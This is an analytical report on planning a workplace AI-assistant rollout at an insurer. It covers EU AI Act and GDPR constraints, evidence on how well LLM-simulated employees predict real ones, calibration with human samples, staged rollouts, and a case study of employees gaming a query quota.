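*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, including faces, voices and typing rhythm. Software that infers a team's mood from video calls is therefore illegal, and an employer can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The safety exception doesn't allow general monitoring of stress either.

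Under this interpretation, the ban doesn't cover a simulation based on questionnaires and calendars, even if it predicts how engaged or resentful someone will feel. If the insurer added voice recordings from meetings to infer how people felt, it would probably break the law. It is less clear whether the ban covers written messages. The Commission treats analysing the emotional tone of a text as non-biometric, but its example is an article, not an employee's emails. A court could also interpret the ban more broadly, because the ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data and the guidelines are not binding. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also uncertain whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as an intention to resign.

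A second set of rules covers "high-risk" systems. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists workplace examples from the Commission's draft, including tools that allocate work, set pay, assess performance or monitor behaviour. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. A simulation that assigns work to individual underwriters based on their predicted behaviour would probably count as high-risk, while one that only compares training plans for a whole department may not. The Act exempts some low-risk systems in these areas, but not systems that profile individuals, and a replica of a named employee would very likely count as profiling.

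The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A supplier that swaps in a new language model every few months may struggle to argue that its system is unmodified.

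The postponement also delays the Act's duty to tell staff. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) mistakenly cites this article as an existing duty to consult workers. The article only requires employers to inform them, and it does not apply until December 2027. The piece is right that a duty to consult already exists, but that duty comes from older laws, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms the AI Act leaves intact. One of these laws, a 2002 directive, requires larger employers to inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to change substantially how people work. The assistant's rollout could trigger that duty whether or not anyone simulates it first.

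Data protection law already applies, and it complicates consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board considered this unlikely in most employment relationships, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer would therefore usually need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It should still ask staff for permission, for the ethical reasons Vaid and Whillans give.

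The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for a new purpose. The insurer collected its personnel records to pay and manage people, and its calendars exist to arrange meetings, so it would have to justify using either in a simulation. Profiling employees with a new technology would almost certainly also require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

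A Hungarian case shows that the GDPR can reach further than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop the analysis and stressed that employees' subordinate position required a separate weighing of interests. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric. A simulation that infers feelings from emails could face the same objections even if the AI Act's ban does not cover it.

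The rights of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a company, vary by country. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives them a say in whether and how an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Staff questionnaires also need the works council's agreement, and a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense. A German insurer would therefore have to negotiate before it collected the first trust score. The negotiations could take longer than the simulation, and the works council might reasonably ask to see the results for every plan, including those management rejected.

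## How well simulated employees predict real ones

A simulated workforce is useful only if it behaves like the real one, and researchers have checked this in several ways. Some compare a simulated group's answers with a real group's, and others compare each replica with the person it imitates. Researchers can also follow simulated people over time, or change something and see whether simulated and real people respond by the same amount. Each test matters for a different decision:

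| What the simulation has to match | What the insurer could use it for |
|---|---|
| The group's answers | Deciding how many licences to buy |
| Each individual's answers | Deciding whom to train first |
| Change over time | Predicting whether trust will fall after the launch and then recover |
| The effect of an intervention | Choosing between a weekly target and paid training |

A simulation can accurately predict how many employees will use a tool without predicting who they will be, when they will start or what would change their minds. If half of the 300 underwriters will become regular users, a program that flips a coin for each of them will usually come close to the right total, even though it has no information about any of them.

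### Groups and individuals

The best-known result comes from the Stanford replicas of 1,052 Americans described in the previous section. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported that the replicas reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This score adjusts for people's inconsistency. For example, if people repeat 80% of their original answers and their replicas match 68% of the original answers, the score is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%.

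*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for caution about Park's results. Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's topics. Park's team also measured correlation across questions for each person, which can make a replica seem more specific to that person than it is. Most people agree with certain statements and reject others, so a model that knows only the typical answer to each question will correlate well with almost anyone's answers.

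Peng and colleagues instead measured correlation across people for each question, which shows whether a model can tell one person from another. They built "digital twins", their name for replicas of real individuals, by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. The twins and their human counterparts then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The team also tested models that had less information:

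| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so even random answers score well. Giving the model a person's 500 answers barely improved accuracy over giving it no information about that person. The answers helped more with ranking people, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation. If half of the underwriters will become regular users and the insurer uses such twins to pick the 150 most likely to do so, about 90 of those picked will become regular users, compared with 75 if it picks at random.

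The twins weren't very good at predicting group averages either. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from asking ten people, but their calculation squares an average error, which understates the effect of large misses. In a direct comparison of average errors, a random sample of five people would do as well as the twins. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

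The twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than their human counterparts did and found targeted online advertising less intrusive, so forecasts based on them may overstate how readily employees will accept AI tools. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so an employer that simulates both its managers and its call-centre staff may get a better forecast for the managers.

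Better models may reduce these errors, but the study shows little sign of it so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the highest correlation of any version, at 0.23. People may be hard to predict from questionnaires. When the team trained an ordinary machine-learning model on real answers to each new question, it needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. An employer that can ask 180 staff its question could therefore predict how the rest would answer relative to one another about as well without a language model.

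The study closest to an AI rollout is *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026), by two researchers at Adobe, which sells document software. Wang and Siu interviewed 51 American knowledge workers about how they handled documents and what they thought of AI. The workers then looked at mock-ups of four AI tools for answering questions across several documents, highlighting key passages, turning documents into interactive audio and carrying out multi-step tasks. They rated each tool with questions from the Technology Acceptance Model and said how likely they were to recommend it. Three days later they rated the tools again.

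The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imitate each worker. For every question, the software retrieved the most relevant parts of the worker's interview, prompted the model to reflect on them, and then prompted it to answer.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches with the first ratings | Share of people's own retest rate | Distance from the real spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
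| The same people, three days later | 44.6% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Model with interview and job details | 30.0% | 67% | 0.23 |
| Model with job details only | 25.9% | 58% | 0.39 |
| Model with no information | 25.6% | 57% | 1.06 |

The 67% is only ten percentage points higher than the 57% for a model given no information about anyone. That model rated almost every tool 6 out of 7, which was often right because many people liked the tools. The differences between the three models were not statistically significant at the individual level.

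The interviews were more useful for predicting the group. The last column shows roughly how many points, on average, the simulated answers would have to move on the seven-point scale to reproduce the real spread. With interviews, the simulated spread was almost as close to people's first ratings as their own second ratings were, except on the question about recommending the tools, where the distance was 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the second ratings.

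Wang and Siu conclude that simulated employees could help a company screen early ideas but should not stand in for particular people. That seems fair for 51 people's ratings of mock-ups, but it doesn't follow that the simulated workers would have used the tools as often as real ones. Simulating one concept test cost $1.27, about a tenth of what a human participant cost.

### Missing refusals

Wang and Siu found that real and simulated workers raised much the same themes in their written and spoken comments on the audio tool. Both wanted to listen to long documents while commuting, and both worried about accuracy and privacy. But about 30% of the real workers rejected the tool outright, while only one simulated worker was comparably dismissive. The ratings had partly hidden this difference.

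Real people gave reasons for not using the tool at all. One worked at a desktop computer and had no use for a tool that ran only on a phone. Another disliked audiobooks and needed to read the text. The simulated workers nearly always criticized the tool in ways that suggested they would adopt it if someone improved it.

Underestimating how many employees will refuse to use a tool may be the most damaging error in an adoption forecast. Suppose 30% of an insurer's 300 underwriters would never use an AI assistant and 60% of the rest would become regular users, for a total of 126. If the simulation predicts that only 2% will refuse but gets the 60% right, it will forecast about 176 users, and an insurer that relies on it will buy 50 licences too many.

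Missing a refusal can cause larger forecast errors when people wait for their colleagues to adopt first. In the earlier example of Team A, ten people had thresholds from 0 to 9, and all of them adopted the assistant. If the person with a threshold of 2 refuses instead, adoption stops at two people, because everyone else is waiting for at least three. A simulation that misses that refusal will be wrong about eight people.

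An employer also needs to know why people refuse to use an AI assistant. Underwriters who find the assistant confusing may start using it after an hour of training, but training won't help someone whose files it can't open. A simulation that treats every objection as a request for improvement will overstate how much training helps.

The 30% comes from one mock-up of an unusual product, so it isn't a base rate for refusing AI tools. Nearly four in five participants already felt positive about AI for document work, so an ordinary workforce might reject the same tool more often. The simulated ratings did better than the simulated comments, since the models with interviews gave the lowest scores about as often as real people did. The insurer should therefore trust a count of low simulated ratings more than what simulated employees say in interviews, though the models may assign the low ratings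 to the wrong people even when the count is correct.

Training may explain the missing refusals, because developers train language models to be helpful and constructive. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study viewed technology favourably, which fits this explanation. Models can refuse if a prompt pushes them to, as Qi and colleagues found when none of their sceptical business owners bought the camera system. But a refusal produced this way doesn't show how many real employees would refuse. Asking 30 underwriters what would stop them from using the assistant would be cheaper and more reliable.

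### Change from day to day

An employer may also want to know how employees' attitudes will change after a launch. Vaid and Whillans (2026), who proposed the simulated workforce described in the previous section, tested part of language models' ability to predict this in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*. They ran 36 models and analysed the 34 that produced complete results. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of the studies in this section.

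In one study, researchers invented 300 employees, with personalities drawn from published norms, and had one language model write a story about each employee's day for each of six workdays. Every model they tested then read the same stories and, answering as the employee at 5:30 pm, rated engagement, psychological safety, creativity and trust in the team.

The models usually reproduced the direction of known links between personality and psychological states, such as more conscientious people being more engaged, and agreed with published research in 84.3% of cases on average. They did much worse at simulating how employees respond to events, mostly moving feelings in the right direction but by far too little. Across days, the correlation between what happened to a simulated employee and how the employee felt was about 0.05, while published studies of real people report between 0.20 and 0.70.

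The 84.3% is less impressive than it looks because the prompt included each employee's usual level of engagement, trust and so on, which Vaid and Whillans had calculated from personality using published results. A model could get most of the directions right by repeating the levels in the prompt. This may be why model size hardly mattered. One of the smallest models got every direction right, although its day-to-day variation was further from the human norm than any other model's.

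The low daily correlations also need careful interpretation. All 34 models were given stories written by the same model, so if those stories made a bad meeting sound much like a good one, every model would have looked unresponsive. Vaid and Whillans also point out that states such as trust vary little from day to day, which leaves less variation for events to explain. When they tried states that vary more, such as exhaustion and fatigue, the correlation rose from 0.023 to at most 0.075. This is still well below the lowest human figure, so the stability of states like trust can't fully explain the low correlations.

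The benchmark compared invented people with published averages and followed no real employees. Its six days were also too short to show whether trust recovers three months after a launch. Vaid and Whillans describe predicting changes in particular people's states as a separate, harder problem. Until someone solves it, the insurer shouldn't rely on a simulated forecast that a weekly target will lower trust by 0.4 points, but it could reasonably treat the forecast as a reason to measure trust before and after the launch.

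### The effect of a plan

Choosing between rollout plans requires predicting how much each would change behaviour. The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated groups to estimate each treatment's effect. The estimates correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects, at least matching the accuracy of human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain all of this accuracy.

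A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If a model doubled every effect, the correlation would still be perfect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, notes that GPT-4's estimates were too large on average. The correlation also covers 70 very different experiments, whereas an insurer usually has to choose between a few similar plans, which are harder to rank.

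Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou ran a similar test on 156 experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none.

Together, these figures would make a positive result from a simulation almost worthless. Suppose the insurer has ten ideas for improving its rollout, and four of them would work. At those rates, the simulation would give positive results for about three of the four good ideas and five of the six bad ones. About 39% of the ideas with positive results would work, compared with 40% of the original ten. This estimate is pessimistic, because the 81% and the 83% are upper limits that may come from different models. Some of the human studies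 may also have been too small to detect real effects. The example still shows why an employer should ask how often a simulation gives positive results for ideas that don't work.

Simulated workers can greatly exaggerate how much an intervention motivates people. In *Using AI-Simulated Personas to Explore Motivational Interventions*, Westover (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier, play 240 new employees hired to phone university alumni for donations. Some received ordinary training, some also heard about a student whom donations had helped, and others reflected on the purpose of their work. The student's story raised motivation by 3.15 standard deviations and the reflection exercise by 3.97. The human studies Westover cites found effects of about 0.3 to 0.45 for the first kind of intervention and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second.

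Part of this gap arises because standardised effects divide the change in the average answer by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. If training raises motivation by half a point and real workers' answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect is 0.4. If simulated workers' answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same half-point increase gives an effect of 1.7. Employers can avoid this distortion by asking for effects in points or percentages. Even then, Westover's simulation has no human comparison group, so it can't show how much of the effect was real.

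*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses a much better comparison, an international experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each person's beliefs, policy support, and actions, which were measured by a task in which people could work to have up to eight trees planted.

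On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's average error on belief across the 62 countries was less than 7 points, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. But the models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on average. An error of that size could erase or reverse the 8-point increase in regular use that the previous section's invented simulation found from paid training. A user who saw only the belief result could easily be persuaded that the simulation works.

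Some of the 9-point error may come from noise in the human data. The experiment has only about 80 people for each combination of country and message, so chance alone would put the measured effects off by a few points. But noise doesn't explain the whole error, because simple statistical models trained on part of the experiment's data were off by about 4 points, though no employer has such data before a rollout.

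Li and Ji also found that a simulation could match a country's answers accurately but be wrong about how those answers would change. Only three countries were among both the ten where GPT-4o-mini best matched individual answers and the ten where it best estimated the effects. Even if a simulated Leeds office reproduces last year's staff survey, the insurer still has no good reason to trust the simulation's prediction of the effect of a weekly target there.

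Actions were the hardest to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort in the tree-planting task was only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. When Li and Ji told the models to reason from a person's values to beliefs and then to actions, the errors in the estimated effects fell by 34% to 43%, but the correlation rose to 0.75, making the simulated people's actions far too consistent with their beliefs.

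The models underestimated the intention–behaviour gap. A simulated underwriter who approves of the assistant will probably use it, while a real one may approve of it and still work as before. Li and Ji tried telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes. This slightly improved one estimate, left another almost unchanged and made a third worse.

Changing the plan in a prompt may also change the employee being simulated, which *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls "user drift". A prompt that mentions paid training might produce ambitious staff at a well-funded employer, while one that mentions a weekly target might produce resentful staff at a strict one. The forecaster would then be comparing different workforces as well as different plans. Asking the model about things the plan could not have affected, such as an underwriter's education or earlier career, would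 reveal some of this drift.

The prompts probably explain part of why simulated employees barely react to a bad day while simulated workers react strongly to one inspiring story. An experiment puts the intervention at the centre of a short text, while a simulated workday mentions it among meetings, deadlines and a description of how the person usually feels. If so, a forecaster could make the same training plan look powerful or useless by giving it more or less space in the prompt.

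These studies provide indirect evidence for simulating a rollout, because none compares a simulated forecast with what employees did when their employer introduced an AI tool. Wang and Siu's participants rated mock-ups, and the employees in Westover and in Vaid and Whillans were invented. Li and Ji studied real behaviour, but only in a single online task.

Simulations also have the least evidence to draw on in cases like the rollout of a new tool. In a 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman argued that language models may do well at filling gaps in existing data, such as missing survey answers, but shouldn't be expected to do as well when extrapolating to new scenarios. For example, people tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. Peng and colleagues' twins did so too in a well-known version of the experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed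 version.

Simulation may still help to sort plans roughly. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved smaller effects. An employer could reasonably use a simulation to question a plan that looks disastrous, but not to choose between two that look similar.

### Calibration on human data

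Calibration on human data means correcting simulated answers with a small sample of real ones from the same population. Hullman and colleagues prefer this to the more common practice of checking a simulation on one question and trusting it on another. Calibration doesn't require an accurate simulation, because the real answers can be used to measure its error.

Suppose the insurer simulates 1,000 of its 2,000 office staff and asks how willing they are to use the assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average is 5.8. It then puts the same question to 60 of the other staff, chosen at random, and to their replicas. The real staff average 4.9, while their replicas average 5.7. The correction is:

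*corrected average = real average + w × (average of the 1,000 simulated staff − average of the 60 replicas)*

With the weight w set to 1, the corrected average is 4.9 + (5.8 − 5.7) = 5.0. The replicas were 0.8 points too enthusiastic, which the calculation corrects. The replicas of the 60 people also scored slightly lower than the other 1,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly more reluctant than average, so the estimate moves up by 0.1.

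The simulation contributes only that adjustment, and its value depends on how well the replicas reflect differences between people. If they reflect them badly, the 0.1 is mostly noise and the weight should be smaller. If the replicas' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with real people's answers and the same spread, the best weight is about 0.19 and the corrected average is 4.92. A weight of 1 would then make the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation, as if the insurer had asked only 36 people instead of 60.

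With the best weight, the gain in precision is:

*equivalent number of real people = n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))*

Here n is the number of real people, N is the number of additional simulated people, and r is the correlation between replicas and the people they imitate. For the insurer, n is 60 and N is 1,000:

| Correlation between replicas and real staff | The 60 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
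| 0.2, the average for Peng and colleagues' twins | 62 answers |
| 0.5 | 79 answers |
| 0.8 | 151 answers |

At a correlation of 0.2, the insurer could get the same benefit by asking two more people. Simulating a million employees instead of 1,000 would not help, because the limit comes from how well each replica matches its person. Low accuracy for individuals therefore matters even to an employer that only wants an average.

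Real applications have also produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project, which used 100 human responses to large social surveys, had a gain of up to 14%. A 14% gain could be worthwhile when each human answer is expensive, as in a medical trial, but a two-minute staff survey is cheap. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the simulation's error still needs the simulation.

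The method requires the 60 people to be a random sample of the staff. If they are volunteers, the correction will move the forecast towards the volunteers' opinions. Even a correct average doesn't show how many people would refuse. An average of 4.9 could mean that nearly everyone answered 5, or that 30% answered 2 and the rest about 6. The insurer should therefore calibrate the share of people who refuse separately, using the same formula with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else.

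A correction for one plan may not work for another. If replicas overstate enthusiasm for voluntary use by 0.8 points, they could overstate it for a weekly target by 0.2 or 2 points. This is a serious concern because the errors of Li and Ji's models differed from one message to the next. The insurer would need to ask real staff about each plan it wants to compare.

Calibration also corrects only the outcome measured in the real sample. Before deployment, the 60 staff can say how willing they are to use the assistant, so the corrected 5.0 is a better estimate of stated willingness, but it still needs adjusting for the gap between intention and behaviour. To calibrate a forecast of actual use, the insurer has to give the assistant to some of its staff, under the plan it intends to follow, and record what they do.

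## Rolling out in stages and revising the forecast

The insurer now has three conflicting forecasts for its 300 underwriters, based on past rollouts, the corrected staff survey and the pilot. It has to combine them before the launch. It can then introduce the assistant in stages to test the combined forecast while there is still time to change the plan.

### Combining the estimates

One simple method treats each estimate as if it came from watching a certain number of people. Suppose past rollouts suggest that 40% of underwriters will become regular users. The insurer trusts that base rate about as much as it would trust seeing 4 regular users among 10 underwriters. A pilot then finds that 35 of 50 participants are active. If every participant counts in full, the combined forecast is

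*(4 + 35) ÷ (10 + 50) = 65%*

But the participants volunteered, so the insurer may decide to count each of them as 0.3 of a person. The 35 active participants then count as 10.5 and all 50 count as 15:

*(4 + 10.5) ÷ (10 + 15) = 58%*

Neither the 10 nor the 0.3 has to be a pure guess. A base rate is worth more when past rollouts had similar results:

*people the base rate is worth = m × (1 − m) ÷ s² − 1*

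Here m is the average rate of regular use in past rollouts and s is its standard deviation from one rollout to another. With an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the base rate has as much weight as data on about ten people. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that drops to five people.

The weight on the pilot depends on how far pilots usually miss the rollouts that follow them. With 50 participants and a result of 70%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. Suppose volunteers, extra coaching and similar differences typically add a gap of another 10 points. Then:

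*weight = 6.5² ÷ (6.5² + 10²) = 0.3*

An employer with no record of past pilots has to guess the gap, so it should see how much the guess matters:

| Typical gap between pilot and rollout | Weight on the pilot | Base rate worth 5 people | Worth 10 | Worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.1 | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 63% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 points | 0.6 | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| None | 1 | 67% | 65% | 59% |

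If the insurer would buy the same number of licences at 50% as at 65%, it can stop arguing about the weight. Otherwise, it should buy them in batches.

A larger pilot of the same kind would hardly help. With 500 volunteers, the chance error shrinks to 2 points but the 10-point gap remains. Each volunteer's weight therefore falls to 0.04, and the 500 count as about 20 people. If 70% were active, the forecast would be 60% instead of 58%.

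Counting the volunteers in full also makes the forecast look too certain. At full weight, the true rate has an 80% chance of lying between 57% and 73%. At a weight of 0.3, that range widens to between 46% and 70%.

The insurer should correct the pilot's figure for any error whose direction it already knows, then lower the pilot's weight only for the problems that remain, because a lower weight does not correct a known error. If reweighting for volunteers lowers the pilot's figure from 70% to 50%, the combined forecast drops from 58% to 46%, a bigger change than most disagreements about the weight would produce.

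The survey forecast of 45% can be added in the same way. If it is given the weight of five people, the 58% falls to 56%. But the insurer based that forecast on its claims handlers' survey answers and later behaviour. If the past rollouts behind the base rate included the same handlers, adding both estimates counts them twice.

### Switching teams in a random order

In a staged rollout, an employer introduces a tool in waves and compares the groups that have switched with the groups still waiting. Medical researchers call the randomised version a stepped wedge trial. Suppose the insurer has 30 underwriting teams and draws lots to put ten in each of three waves. The table shows letters finished per underwriter per week, in bold once a team has the assistant:

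| | January | February–March | April–May | June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 20 | **22** | **23** | **24** |
| Wave 2 | 20 | 21 | **23** | **24** |
| Wave 3 | 20 | 21 | 22 | **24** |

Wave 1 went from 20 letters to 22 when it switched to the assistant, while the waiting teams went from 20 to 21 over the same months, so the assistant added only one letter. By June every team has the assistant, and the insurer can no longer separate its effect from whatever else is raising output.

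The insurer compares wave 1's actual use of the assistant with the forecast, then revises the forecast for waves 2 and 3. Suppose 52 of wave 1's 100 underwriters become regular users. The insurer chose the first teams by lot, so this result doesn't need to be lowered to account for volunteers. But teammates resemble one another, so with the design effect of 1.9 used earlier, the 100 underwriters provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Combining this result with the 58% forecast gives a revised forecast of 54% for the remaining waves.

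*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) argues that the design is easiest to justify when an organisation has to phase in a change anyway. If nobody doubts that the change helps, making some groups wait just to measure the benefit is hard to defend. Most employers can't train everyone in the same week, so they will introduce the tool in waves whether or not they randomise the order.

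The University of Wisconsin's hospital system was in this position with an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinicians' notes. Its team randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* says the team chose this design because switching all clinicians at once was impractical. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about research methods, reports that burnout fell by 20% and that clinicians spent 30 minutes less on work outside working hours. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, reports no significant improvement in professional fulfilment.

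Everyone in that trial had the scribe from week 13, so the finding that the benefits lasted until week 24 depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the scribe. The clinicians also knew whether they had it when they rated their own burnout.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how Alibaba introduced an AI assistant for customer service in just two stages. The company gave it to a random 2,895 of 5,940 new agents on 23 January 2024, and to all its agents on 20 February, the day after the experiment ended. Those four weeks included the Lunar New Year, so comparing agents before and after would have mixed up the assistant's effect with the holiday's. Comparing the randomly chosen agents with the other new agents over the same weeks avoids this problem. But every agent in the experiment had less than a year's experience, so it gave no direct evidence about how the assistant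 would affect experienced agents.

### What can spoil the comparison

Managers often want to choose who goes first, but doing so undermines the design. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, criticised a plan to introduce an antibiotics programme in four hospital wards in order of how many pneumonia patients each expected. That order would have made it impossible to separate the programme's effect from other changes over time. Success could also have distorted the results, because a ward that discharged patients sooner would have had more free beds and received different patients. Managers at the insurer could distort the results in a similar way if they send difficult letters to whichever teams have the assistant.

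Without a random order, the comparison relies on parallel trends, the assumption that all groups would have changed by the same amount if none had switched. Groups may start at different levels, but if the Leeds office was already improving faster than the others, the comparison will count that as an effect of the assistant. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) sets out several versions of the assumption. Some apply only to groups that eventually switch, which matters when groups that never switch are unusual.

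Random order does not stop groups from changing their behaviour before they switch, and *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) also assumes that they don't. An underwriter who knows that the assistant arrives in April may put off a batch of routine letters in March, which makes the waiting teams look slow and exaggerates the assistant's benefit.

Waiting teams may also change because of outside events. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* calls this a "rising tide" and gives the example of a British patient-safety programme, where outside pressures changed behaviour at hospitals with and without the programme. If waiting underwriters started using a public chatbot, the effect would be similar. The comparison would still measure what the insurer's assistant adds, but that might be close to zero even though AI had greatly changed the work.

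The waves also have to be far enough apart. In the earlier example of the productivity J-curve, output fell by 7% in the first week and then improved by one percentage point a week. If the second wave started after six weeks, the first comparison would show an average loss of 4.5% from a tool that eventually raises output by 6%.

Growing effects can also bias the standard regression, because some of its comparisons are with teams that have already switched. Suppose wave 1's gain grows from one letter to three while wave 2 switches and gains one. Subtracting wave 1's improvement from wave 2's gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the assistant appears to do harm. Newer methods avoid this by comparing switching teams only with teams that haven't switched.

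### The medical-device company

The best example of revising a rollout in stages comes from a company that had not planned the stages. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical device maker that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees on 1 March 2025. The assistant answered questions about products, customers and regulations. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

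The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if they kept missing it. The mandate seems to have brought in many new users, but by the end of June only 59.1% of employees had tried the assistant.

The logs showed widespread gaming. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use surged in the last days of each month. Gong and colleagues had a language model judge whether each query related to the employee's job, and three people checked a sample of its judgements. They found that 31% of queries were personal, off-task, or repeats of one the same employee had already sent that month.

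In July, after branches complained that meeting the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at the logs. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched immediately, and eight switched between August and December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year, so the researchers could compare branches under the two targets in the same month.

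| Change in monthly queries per employee | All employees | Those previously near 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −29 | −59 | +1 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26 | −39 | −13 |
| Other work-related | −3 | −20 | +14 |

Total queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop came from repeated or off-task ones. The average change in work-related queries was small because employees who had previously sent close to 200 queries sent 20 fewer work-related ones a month, while everyone else sent 14 more. Some of those 20 queries may also have been filler, since an employee can meet a quota with sensible questions whose answers nobody needs.

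Monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500 or so salespeople whose results the researchers could see. This estimate is much weaker than the others because the salespeople worked in only eight branches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

The size of the gain is also hard to explain. In the study, sending 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries correlated with about 0.7% higher sales, a tenth of the estimated gain. Saved time doesn't obviously account for the rest, because 30 queries at two minutes each take only an hour a month. The true gain may be near the bottom of the interval, or something else may have changed in the branches that switched.

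Nobody randomised the order in which branches switched. Gong and colleagues found no significant differences between branches that switched and branches that didn't, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but tests on only 42 branches can miss differences that matter. Before the change, 51% of employees were active in the average branch that later switched, compared with 39% in the others. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the drop in work-related queries grew from about 3 to 9 a month, more than a quarter of the total fall in queries. The lower target therefore seems to have removed mostly worthless queries, but it may also have removed some useful ones.

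The study also can't show what the original mandate achieved, because the mandate began everywhere at once and more employees might have tried the assistant in April anyway. It can't show whether a target of 100 is better than a target of 50 or no target. The company could have answered some of these questions by randomly assigning branches to different targets.

### Early signals in usage logs

A company can tell from usage logs within weeks how a rollout is going, but first use is a poor predictor of lasting use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* counted engineers as retained if they used the new tool on at least 5 of the 14 days after first opening it. Engineers who had often used Copilot in their code editors had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool but 12% to 15% lower odds of being retained, perhaps because they already had an alternative they liked.

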